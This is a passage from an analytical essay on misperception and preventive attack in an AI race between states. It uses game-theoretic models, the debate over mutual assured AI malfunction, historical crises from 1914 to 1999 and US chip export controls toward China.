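The average score rises to about 2.91. The effects of most errors now end within a few rounds, because one of the players soon lets a perceived defection pass.

More forgiveness would produce more cooperation, but it would also reward exploitation. Against an opponent who forgives a third of perceived defections, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 2.98, while one who always cooperates averages 2.90. With these payoffs and a 5% error rate, alternating scores higher unless the forgiveness rate is about 27% or lower. At 27%, cooperation settles at about 89%. Too much forgiveness is therefore risky, as too much reassurance is in the deterrence model, but a player can safely forgive about a quarter of perceived defections.

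Biased errors are worse for tit-for-tat than random ones. If players sometimes mistake cooperation for defection but never make the opposite mistake, cooperation eventually disappears because nothing restores it. Players who forgive a third of the defections they perceive still cooperate about 91% of the time. A government that suspects its analysts of a negativity bias therefore has more reason to leave some apparent provocations unanswered.

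The model leaves out a lot, including differences in how harsh a reply can be. Players have only two moves, so a reply can never be harsher than the provocation, and the players fall into feuds that don't escalate. If replies could vary in severity, and each side returned exactly the harm it thought it had suffered but overestimated that harm by 20%, the tenth reply would be about six times as harsh as the original act.

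The players also have no beliefs about each other's type and cannot talk. A real government can ask a rival about a strange move before responding to it, and may trust the explanation if the two sides have dealt honestly before. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because an analyst who misunderstands a rival's AI programme this month will probably misunderstand it next month for the same reason.

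Perhaps most important for AI, the game always has another round with the same payoffs. A player can risk forgiving a defection when the loss is 3 points and it will have many chances to recover them. But a government that expects a rival to gain a permanent advantage may believe it will have no later rounds in which to recover.

### The threshold for preventive action

A preventive attack is meant to weaken a rival now because a later conflict looks worse. A preemptive attack is meant to come just before the rival's own attack. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive war usually isn't.

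In the simplest account, an observer attacks if its belief that the rival is hostile, multiplied by the loss it expects from leaving a hostile rival alone, exceeds the cost of acting. With $p$ for the belief, $L$ for the loss and $C$ for the cost, the observer attacks when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If the loss is 100 and the cost is 40, the threshold for attacking is 40%. In the earlier example of soldiers at a data centre, an observer who overlooked the thefts raised their estimate from 30% to 63% and would therefore attack, while one who knew about them raised it only to 33% and would wait.

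An attack may also fail. If it succeeds with probability $s$, the threshold becomes $C/(sL)$. The table compares covert sabotage ($C = 2$, $s = 0.1$) with an open bombing campaign ($C = 60$, $s = 0.7$). $C$ includes the expected harm from retaliation.

| Loss expected from a hostile rival | Belief needed for sabotage | Belief needed for bombing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | Above 100%, so never |
| 100 | 20% | 86% |
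| 1,000 | 2% | 9% |

Attacks with little downside for the attacker have low thresholds even when they rarely work, which fits Mueller's warning that a low chance of success does little to deter an attacker who risks almost nothing. Sabotage can also escalate, because a victim who discovers it and has to guess what else the attacker has planned will raise its own estimate of the attacker's hostility. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may have limited effects, which is a reason to keep $s$ low for sabotage.

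In the last row, a government fears losing everything, so almost any suspicion justifies sabotage and a fairly weak one justifies bombing. If the government puts the chance that its rival is hostile at 3%, and misreads one act as four times as likely to come from a hostile rival as from a harmless one, its estimate rises to 11%. That is above the threshold for bombing, even though the government still thinks the rival is probably harmless.

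Patell and Guest list three things that America's rivals might doubt: that AI could ever give a state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten their survival. A rival that gives these probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, each assuming that the earlier ones are true, sees a 10% chance that all three are true. If it then mistakes an ordinary expansion of data centres for the final stage of a secret project, the second probability might rise to 0.8, which would double the overall chance to 20%. If the rival would attack once that chance passed 15%, misreading American capability could be enough to trigger an attack, even if its view of American intentions had not changed.

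A government has even more reason to attack if it thinks its rival might strike first out of fear. For example, a government that expects to lose 20 by waiting and 30 by attacking will wait. If it then comes to think there is a 20% chance that its rival will strike first, causing a further loss of 60, its expected loss from waiting rises by 12, to 32. Attacking now looks better if it would prevent the rival's strike. The rival can reason the same way. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes this spiral for two powers that each suspect the other of being close to superintelligence.

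### The dispute over a decisive AI advantage

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the strongest claims about preventive action. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. Because either outcome would threaten rivals' survival, they argue, rivals will act first to disable the project by sabotaging training runs, launching cyberattacks or, if necessary, physically attacking data centres. They conclude that no great power, knowing this, will dare to bid openly for dominance. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

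MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it depends on a willingness to attack before the rival's project succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate. Mazarr considers this an inversion of Cold War logic, in which stability came from both sides knowing that a first strike would not protect them from retaliation.

A state has to attack a rival's project before the project succeeds, so it must decide when the project has become dangerous, and a misreading could be disastrous. AI Frontiers gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service. American officials might conclude that China was surging toward superintelligence and order sabotage, and China might retaliate. The opposite error, missing a real breakthrough, could leave the United States facing a superintelligent rival. A government that fears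 missing a breakthrough most will accept many false alarms to avoid it.

Chips and data centres are also imperfect evidence of progress. DeepSeek's R1 showed that better algorithms could achieve a great deal with less computing power, and such improvements are harder to see from outside. Trying to find out more can make matters worse, because spying to check on a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its work.

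*Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges some of this and calls for states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeat that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy, and they rely on stabilising measures to contain the danger. This is a serious reply to anyone who rejects MAIM as too dangerous, but it assumes that governments will believe such an advantage is near.

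Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and they use this premise against those who want the United States to race. They argue that a race makes sense only if the premise is true and states understand it. But then America's rivals would understand it too, and would see an American project as a threat to their survival. The United States could avoid the danger of attack only if its rivals didn't know what was at stake, which contradicts the argument for racing; if it could keep an enormous project secret, which is unlikely; or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves, in which case an American victory is far from assured.

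They recognise that attacking a nuclear power itself threatens the attacker's survival. But they argue that a rival might expect a limited attack to lead only to a limited war, and might prefer that risk to certain permanent inferiority. In terms of the inequality, $L$ has become so large that even a high $C$ no longer deters.

Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, disputes the size of $L$. He doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, would allow a state to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in one strike or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such a strike beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect them from networks. A state that can still retaliate is hard to conquer, so losing the AI race would be far from fatal, and Fearon sees less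 reason for extreme measures to avoid it.

Mazarr's objections also apply to the other terms. He argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, which makes $C$ very high and $s$ low. He also expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would bring a decisive advantage or clearly justify an attack. This is also a problem for deterrence, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* treats a clearly communicated red line as part of any deterrent threat, and a gradual process has no natural place to draw one.

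Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND have examined the question most directly. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also finds that a preventive attack is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leader may therefore be more likely to attack than a desperate laggard, contrary to the usual picture.

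Beijing might not want to attack. Mueller suggests that China could be content to let the United States reach AGI first, hoping to copy the technology and put it to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, not an approaching moment of strategic defeat.

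RAND researchers make a good case that open attack on a great power would be costly and probably futile. But their arguments concern the actual values of $L$ and $s$, and a leader would decide whether to attack based on perceived values. Mazarr concedes that leaders who expect a sudden, decisive advantage might act on that belief even if it is false, but he expects AI's gradual progress to be obvious enough to calm them. This is plausible for leaders with good technical advice, though advisers may hear more from people with something to sell. Mueller warns that companies and individuals have strong incentives to exaggerate AGI's power to attract investment. Chinese officials can see these claims too, and may raise their estimates of $L$ as a result.

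Uncertainty could also discourage escalation. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same RAND collection, expect even temporary leads to be uncertain in size and duration, which they think will reduce the incentive for dramatic action. A leader who can't tell how far ahead a rival is may doubt that an attack would help. Whether uncertainty restrains or frightens a government seems to depend on how large a loss it already fears.

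The contributors also disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks a long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments will have to guess about each other throughout it. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage fears speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. A shorter race would create fewer occasions for misreading, but also leave less time to correct a misreading before somebody acts on it.

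The RAND case is weaker against covert sabotage, where the attacker has little to lose and may expect to escape blame. Better security would help, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, deterrence under MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. Attacks would seem worthwhile to governments less often, but any attack would be far more dangerous.

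### When a conventional attack looks like a nuclear one

In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), Barry Posen described another difficulty in keeping a war limited. A conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union might have become nuclear even if neither side intended this when it began, because some conventional operations would also have damaged the other side's nuclear forces, or the radars and communications they relied on.

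If NATO aircraft had attacked Soviet air defences to reach targets on the battlefield, they could also have opened a route for nuclear bombers. At sea, an American campaign against Soviet attack submarines could also have sunk submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Soviet commanders would have seen their ability to retaliate shrink, and in the confusion of war they would have struggled to tell whether this was a side effect of the fighting or the start of a disarming strike. They might have dispersed their missiles, given local commanders more authority to fire, or considered using some weapons before losing them. NATO could then have mistaken these measures for preparations to attack.

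The air attacks would have been inadvertent escalation in the strict sense, because officers would have ordered them deliberately without expecting Moscow to see them as nuclear moves. The submarine case is less clear. American naval planners in the 1980s openly discussed threatening Soviet missile submarines to pressure Moscow, so some of the escalation would have been deliberate. Posen's predictions remain untested because the war he described never took place.

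This kind of escalation could also happen in a war fought over something other than AI. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its army or economy. If a data centre that guided drones also processed satellite images for missile warning, an attack meant to stop the drones would also weaken the country's ability to detect a nuclear strike. Its officers would react in much the same way whether or not the attacker had known about the second use.

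AI could also make governments less confident in their nuclear forces before any war begins. Fearon thinks these forces would survive, but he allows that AGI might improve missile defence and the coordinated targeting of an enemy's weapons. Governments might respond by building more nuclear weapons and by changing how they deploy and control them in costly or dangerous ways. A country that had already loosened its control over nuclear weapons out of fear of a rival's AI would have less time to work out the purpose of an attack on its data centres.

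## What historical crises show about accidents and misread intent

The war that Posen described never took place, so evidence about misread acts has to come from real crises. This section compares five episodes between 1914 and 1999 in which one side did something that the other could take for an attack or preparation to attack. The comparison covers what the sender did and why, what cost or danger the act carried, what the other side concluded and how that is known, and what followed. Proving that the observer misread an act requires the observer's files, because the sender's files can prove that the act was an accident but not how the observer interpreted it.

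### The mobilisations of July 1914

On 28 July 1914 Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, which it blamed for the murder of the heir to its throne. Germany had promised to support Austria-Hungary. Russia, which saw itself as Serbia's protector, ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary the next day and a general mobilisation on 30 July. Russian generals wanted full mobilisation because a partial one would have disrupted their plans for fighting Germany as well. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, had come to believe that war was unavoidable.

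Russia's mobilisation order was dangerous because the Russian and German armies had different mobilisation plans. Russian troops could mobilise and then wait behind their own border for weeks. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia's large army was ready, so its plan sent troops into Belgium within days of mobilising. Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising, then mobilised and declared war on 1 August 1914.

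In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990–91), the historian Marc Trachtenberg rejects the view that the crisis was inadvertent escalation, with Germany treating a Russian precaution as the start of an attack. He argues that the political leaders knew general mobilisation would mean war. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had warned Russia on 29 July that further measures would force Germany to mobilise, and that a European war could then hardly be prevented. Sazonov and the Tsar ordered general mobilisation the next day anyway. If they foresaw how Germany would respond, their order was not inadvertent escalation.

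German records do not suggest that officials were careless observers either. Ulrich Trumpener's study of German intelligence in the crisis describes how Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted his officers to get one of the printed Russian mobilisation posters as proof. The Russian order was also useful to Bethmann, because German socialists were more likely to support a war that looked defensive. On 1 August Admiral von Müller, a member of the Kaiser's staff, wrote in his diary that the government had succeeded very well in making Germany look like the country under attack.

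Van Evera (1984) thinks the leaders' main error was believing that the attacker had the advantage in war. He argues that this "cult of the offensive" was a principal cause of the First World War. Armies glorified attack, and civilians shared the belief. A government that believes this will think a few days' delay could lose the war, so it has to answer a rival's mobilisation even if it understands the rival's intentions perfectly. Four years of trench warfare proved the belief badly wrong. If Van Evera is right, 1914 shows that acts can be dangerous even when the other side reads them correctly.

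Part of the disagreement is about what "inadvertent" means. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare attribute to Konrad Jarausch the view that Germany took a calculated risk that went wrong, and they class this as a form of inadvertent war. In that account, Germany may not have wanted a continental war but knew it was risking one, which is different from having its intentions misread.

Trachtenberg also observes that Germany showed little serious interest in a diplomatic settlement until the crisis was almost over. A comment on his work in a forum run by H-Diplo/ISSF, a network of diplomatic historians, replies that the delay fits ordinary bargaining. On this view, only the danger of war, calculated or inadvertent, would make states compromise, so a government might let the danger grow before offering terms. The delay is therefore poor evidence that Germany was committed to fighting.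 The dispute continues, but The National Interest's *The Great War* reports that historians, including German ones, now give more weight to German responsibility than to the idea that the war was a ghastly accident.

### How often fear of attack starts a war

The First World War is one of very few wars that may have begun because a state expected to be attacked first. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and classed only three as pre-emptive. The other two were China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Even these three had other causes. Reiter suggests that leaders hold back partly because striking first harms them politically, for example by losing them foreign support.

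*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure, with a best estimate that 29% of 79 major wars since the Napoleonic Wars were pre-emptive or preventive. For wars after 1945, it estimates between 30% and 39%. The two findings are compatible because the higher count also includes preventive wars. If Reiter's three are the only pre-emptive ones, about twenty of the 79 were preventive. Definitions vary widely in this literature. *Historical Trends on Preemption* even calls the American project to build the atomic bomb a pre-emptive race against Nazi Germany, which Reiter's method would not count because building a weapon does not start a war.

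Reiter's result is good evidence against the idea that mutual fear often sets off wars by itself. It doesn't show that such fear is rare, because he counted only wars, not the times a government feared an attack and waited. Three wars would be alarming if governments had feared an attack only 30 times, but not if they had feared one 3,000 times.

Evidence is also mixed for Van Evera's related theory that wars are more likely when attackers have the advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) finds two facts that support it. Major powers have not fought one another since nuclear weapons made conquest so difficult, and neighbours have fought far more often than states that do not share a border. Otherwise, the European record supports the theory only unevenly.

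### Three incidents in the Cuban Missile Crisis

The theory that war broke out by accident in 1914 influenced the Cuban missile crisis, whether or not it was true. Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, in which she blamed rigid mobilisation timetables for the war, and he talked about it in October 1962. *The National Interest* considers her interpretation mistaken but of considerable value at that moment.

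On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, an American U-2 spy plane flew from Alaska toward the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard for the pilot, Charles Maultsby, to navigate by the stars, and he strayed over the far east of the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect him. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Maultsby ran out of fuel but got home, and neither side fired.

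Khrushchev's interpretation is unusually well documented because he wrote to Kennedy about the flight the next day. He asked whether it was a provocation and pointed out that the Soviet side could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. He may have suspected a provocation, or simply used the incident to show Kennedy how easily things could go wrong. Either way, he did not treat it as a reason to fight, and in the same letter he agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. Kennedy replied that the pilot had made a serious navigational error and promised precautions against another one.

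The day before, the US Air Force had fired an intercontinental missile from California across the Pacific. It had scheduled the test before the crisis and went ahead even though crews at the same base were fitting other missiles with nuclear warheads. Scott Sagan, who describes the launch in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), treats it as a serious danger, since a Soviet observer who knew about the warheads could have taken the test for the start of an attack. No Soviet reaction is known, most likely because nobody in Moscow knew about the launch in time to misread it. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Soviet officers would have interpreted the test.

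A third incident is better evidence of misreading, this time by Americans. Also on 27 October, a Soviet missile crew shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island had given the order without asking Moscow. In Kennedy's secret recordings of his meetings, he and his advisers discuss the attack as an escalation by the Soviet government. This fits Jervis's hypothesis that governments see rivals as more centralised than they are. The administration had planned to bomb the missile site responsible if the Soviets shot down a U-2, but Kennedy chose instead to wait for an answer to his latest proposal. The answer took many hours to arrive because the Moscow-Washington hotline did not yet exist.

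### Able Archer 83

NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons every year in a command-post exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters exchanged messages and hardly any troops moved. In the scenario for November 1983, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually replied with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities. The exercise was meant to train NATO's own staff, though its planners knew that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would be listening.

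Relations were already bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and new American missiles were due in West Germany within weeks. The exercise also had at least four new components, according to the National Security Archive (2013), which publishes declassified documents. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) mentions aircraft that left their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads and new procedures for releasing weapons. Earlier in the same series of exercises, 170 flights had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

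Some Soviet forces prepared to fight. An *Editorial Note* in an official collection of American diplomatic documents reproduces a memorandum by Leonard Perroots, the general in charge of intelligence for US air forces in Europe. According to Perroots, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert on 2 November. If the order applied to all of them, at least 108 armed aircraft were at thirty minutes' readiness. One squadron asked to fly without its jamming pods because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts took this as a sign that it was loading real weapons in a combination it had never carried before. A later intelligence report described preparations in another Soviet air army for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

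American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was propaganda. In 1990, after more than 75 interviews, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets. It thought that some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike, and that the United States might have inadvertently put relations on a "hair trigger". It also criticised the assumption that Soviet leaders must know, as Americans did, that the United States was not going to start a war, which is the same mistake governments make in Jervis's spiral.

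The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that no such scare took place. He uses the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries, which the Board could not see. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave the exercise barely more than a page. A Soviet general recalled that his side listened to an hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear-release channels and believed it would recognise a real order.

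Soviet doctrine also required the Politburo, the country's highest political body, to take part in any decision to strike first. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but its meetings on 15 and 24 November dealt mainly with domestic business. Several senior officials later said that they had never heard of Able Archer or never believed an attack was likely.

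Miles traces most of the case for a war scare to Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer in London who was secretly working for the British. Gordievsky remembered an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November that linked an alert at American bases to preparations for a nuclear strike. Nobody has found the telegram in the archives. Soviet stations abroad had to pass on alarming reports even when they did not believe them, so a rumour sent through official channels could have looked like an assessment.

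Gordievsky also described RYaN, a Warsaw Pact project for detecting a surprise nuclear attack. Its proposed indicators included crowded car parks at government offices, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. Miles shows that RYaN was still a research project in 1983, although many accounts treat it as the source of Soviet alarm. The intelligence services settled on a list of 292 indicators only in 1986, and some of their officers thought the idea far-fetched.

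Miles's evidence about the top leadership is strong, but his argument from timing is weaker. He writes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the scenario moved to nuclear use, and that nobody who feared a disguised attack would have relaxed then. Yet he also describes 7 to 11 November as the period of nuclear use, and the Board found that most Soviet military flights remained suspended until 10 November. Historians have also disagreed about when the exercise took place. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) reprints a letter that uses an American after-action report to correct a scholar who dated the exercise to 2–11 November.

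The archives have gaps too. The historian Vojtech Mastny points out that the East German secret police shredded many files in 1989 but spared those that made its agents look competent or peace-loving. Most Soviet intelligence files remain closed.

The Board's strongest evidence concerns what Soviet air units did, while Miles's concerns what officials in the capitals thought. Commanders in East Germany and Poland could have taken precautions that the Politburo never discussed. Miles's sources offer more ordinary explanations for the alerts, including the routine practice of answering one exercise with another and extra vigilance around the Soviet national holiday on 7 November. The *Editorial Note* accepts that the Soviet military reacted differently from previous years, but says the reason remains unclear. It seems safe to reject the story that the Kremlin was about to launch a first strike,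 but it is still unclear whether some commanders were frightened.

Americans also had to interpret the Soviet alert. Perroots advised his commander not to raise the readiness of American forces in response, and Jones and colleagues suggest that this may have ended the crisis. Perroots wrote that he was uncertain what advice he would have given if he had known what he later found out. His restraint was partly due to ignorance, and better intelligence might have made the situation more dangerous. The holiday also made the alert harder to interpret, because Soviet aircraft would have stayed on the ground for part of that week anyway. He later suggested moving the exercise to another date.

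The belief in a war scare had consequences whether or not it was correct. Torigian's (2021) review of Miles's article, *Article Review 1024*, notes that Reagan's belief in Soviet fear was part of why he sought a more stable relationship with Moscow. If Miles is right, an American misreading of Soviet alarm helped improve relations. But Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser at the time, said in 1988 that the president had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and turn to diplomacy in his second. In McFarlane's account, Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending, and he did not intend to let either change his policy.

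### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an attacking fighter and were not trying to send Tehran a message. The navy's investigation found that the ship's own system had shown the aircraft climbing, although crew members reported it was descending toward them.

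Iran's government called the attack deliberate. American officials made their own explanation harder to believe by first announcing, falsely, that the airliner had been descending outside its normal air corridor. They took several years to acknowledge that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters.

Iran had been at war with Iraq since 1980 and had refused for a year to accept a United Nations ceasefire resolution. It accepted the resolution on 18 July 1988, fifteen days after a US warship mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. Accounts of the decision often say that Iranian leaders, especially Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the acting commander of the armed forces, took the shooting as a sign that the United States was ready to join the war on Iraq's side. If they did, the accident had the effect of a costly signal, because they could expect a government willing to accept the blame for killing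 290 civilians to go much further.

Little documentary evidence supports this inference. In 2006 Rafsanjani published a letter that Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had written to senior officials just before accepting the ceasefire. In it, Khomeini stressed recent defeats, Iraq's chemical weapons and a lack of money. He also reported a military commander's opinion that Iran could not win for at least five years, and then only with enormous new supplies of weapons and after driving the United States out of the Gulf. American power was thus part of the calculation, but the American navy had already deliberately destroyed several Iranian ships and oil platforms in April 1988. The loss of the airliner may have strengthened a conclusion that Iran's leaders had nearly reached, or made it easier to defend in public.

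The Soviet Union had made a similar mistake with the South Korean airliner in 1983. Miles quotes its head of foreign intelligence telling Erich Mielke, the chief of the East German secret police, that the authorities had been "absolutely convinced" that the plane was on a spying mission. Reagan publicly called the attack a massacre and a crime against humanity, and many Americans assumed that the Soviets had known they were shooting at civilians. Five years later, Iranians also found an innocent explanation incredible. At least one government changed its rules after such an error. On 24 November 1983, the Politburo decided not to shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace in the same way.

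### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with precision-guided bombs and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. According to the CIA's director, George Tenet, its officers had used a flawed method to locate the arms agency, and the databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. The American government apologised, paid compensation, and later dismissed one CIA officer and reprimanded six others.

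China's government rejected the explanation as unconvincing. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, and Beijing suspended military contacts and talks on arms control and human rights. Its leaders' private beliefs are harder to establish. In 2001, the pseudonymous writer Zong Hairen published an account of their meetings in which several of them treat the bombing as deliberate, but outsiders cannot verify the account. Some Western journalists also thought the attack was intentional. *The Observer*, a British newspaper, reported in 1999 that NATO had bombed the embassy because it was relaying Yugoslav army signals. American and British officials denied the report. A *New York Times* investigation the following year found no evidence of a deliberate attack.

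Even an analyst in Beijing who was not very hostile to the United States could have suspected it. Suppose that before the bombing he put the chance of a deliberate American attack on the embassy at one in 1,000, and the chance of the Americans hitting it by mistake at only one in 10,000 because he thought their targeting was so good. After the bombing, he should have been 91% sure that it was deliberate. An analyst with the same initial suspicion who knew how carelessly the CIA had chosen this target might have put the chance of a mistake at one in 100, and should have been only 9% sure. Believing that a rival is competent can therefore make its accidents look intentional. The CIA's explanation was also odd enough to invite doubt, because this was the only target the agency had nominated by itself in the campaign.

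The open quarrel was fairly short. The two countries agreed on compensation within months, and in November 1999 they signed a deal that helped China join the World Trade Organization. The military effects seem to have lasted much longer. In *Strategic Substitution* (2022), the political scientist Fiona Cunningham argues that the bombing persuaded Chinese leaders that they had too little leverage over the United States, and led them to invest in precision missiles, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons. They might have wanted these weapons even if they had believed the American explanation, since an accidental attack would also have shown that China could do little in response.

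### Which accidents reach the archives

Famous crises are a biased sample. An officer who correctly recognises an accident has little reason to write much about it, and historians have little reason to look for what he wrote. Suppose governments misread 20 of 1,000 dangerous accidents. If half of the misread accidents are well documented but only 1% of the others are, historians will find about ten of each. They might conclude that governments misread half of all such accidents, when the true figure is 2%.

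One accident that was read correctly became widely known only in the 1990s. On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. Torigian suggests that this incident may be better evidence than Able Archer of whether a crisis would have stayed under control, since Able Archer was an annual exercise that Soviet observers already understood. If the usual account of Petrov's decision is right, Soviet officers distrusted their warning system partly because they did not expect the United States to attack.

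Selection can also make misreadings look rarer than they were. Governments hide embarrassing mistakes, and a misreading that leads to a secret change in war plans may leave no public trace for decades. A misreading that ended in a large nuclear war might leave nobody to study it. The known cases can therefore show how misreadings happen but not how often.

### Which parts of the theory the cases support

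The table compares the cases on the points that matter most to the theory.

| Case | Did the other side misread the sender's intentions? | Best evidence of what it thought | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian mobilisation, 1914 | Probably not in any way that decided the outcome | German government and military records | War |
| Stray U-2, 1962 | Khrushchev raised the possibility of a provocation | His letter to Kennedy | A settlement already under way |
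| Missile test, 1962 | No sign that it did | None | No known reaction |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Disputed, and unlikely among the top leaders | Eastern European archives, interviews and American intelligence | Soviet air alerts, then calm |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Publicly yes; private beliefs are less certain | Official statements and later accounts | A ceasefire, mostly for other reasons |
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | Publicly yes; private beliefs are less certain | Official statements and an unverified account of meetings | Protests, suspended talks and new weapons |

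The cases support the claim that observers mistake accidents for policy. Iran and China both publicly treated an error by a few people as a decision by the American government, and Kennedy's advisers made the same kind of mistake about Soviet officers in Cuba. Explanations helped little where distrust was already high. Khrushchev had just decided to end the crisis when he received Kennedy's account of the stray U-2, whereas China already opposed the Kosovo war when the United States tried to explain the Belgrade bombing.

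These cases give much less support to the claim that misreading leads to escalation. In the only one that ended in a major war, the two sides may have understood each other better than in any of the others. In the rest, leaders who suspected the worst still waited, protested or gave way. If Iranian leaders did take the destruction of the airliner for a threat, their misreading helped to end a war. The deterrence model, in which a show of force makes an opponent yield, explains this better than the spiral model does. China's response to the bombing was closer to a spiral, but it took the form of weapons programmes over many years, so a historian who looked only at the first few weeks would have missed it.

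Reasoning about costs is the part of the theory that is hardest to find in these records. Under Spence's test, an observer would ask whether the act was too costly for a bluffer. The leaders in these crises mostly asked who had ordered the act and what would happen next. Accidents may be the wrong place to look for reasoning about costs, because nobody chose to bear them. A fairer test would be a case in which a government knowingly gave something up and its rival had to decide why.

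## Chips, export controls and remarks between the United States and China

American export controls come close to such a test. Since 2022 the US government has repeatedly blocked sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese officials have had to decide why. The test is imperfect because companies such as Nvidia lost most of the revenue, so the government may be less determined than the size of the losses suggests.

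Public complaints are weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe about these controls. An official who calls a measure hostile may have misunderstood it or understood it correctly. He may also be using it to justify a policy his government had already chosen. The government's actions before the measure are often the best clue.

### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. BIS cited military and human rights concerns, saying that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The chip limits applied only to processors that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second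 or more. Fast data exchange matters when thousands of chips train one model.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the approach a "small yard" with a "high fence", and in April 2023 he denied that it amounted to a technology blockade. American companies lost business. Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue in 2023, and its competitor Applied Materials cut its forecast for one quarter by about $400 million.

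China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to block and suppress Chinese companies, and in December 2022 China complained to the World Trade Organization. In March 2023 President Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, though he was talking about more than chips.

The charge of containment was at least partly right. Three weeks before the rule, Sullivan had said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, including advanced chips, was no longer enough, and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* links the policy partly to a fear that whichever country first built artificial general intelligence would dominate permanently. It also quotes a January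 2025 Axios report in which Biden's senior officials kept returning to the need to stop China from winning in AI. The controls could be "narrow" in the number of technologies they covered and still be intended as "containment" in one of them.

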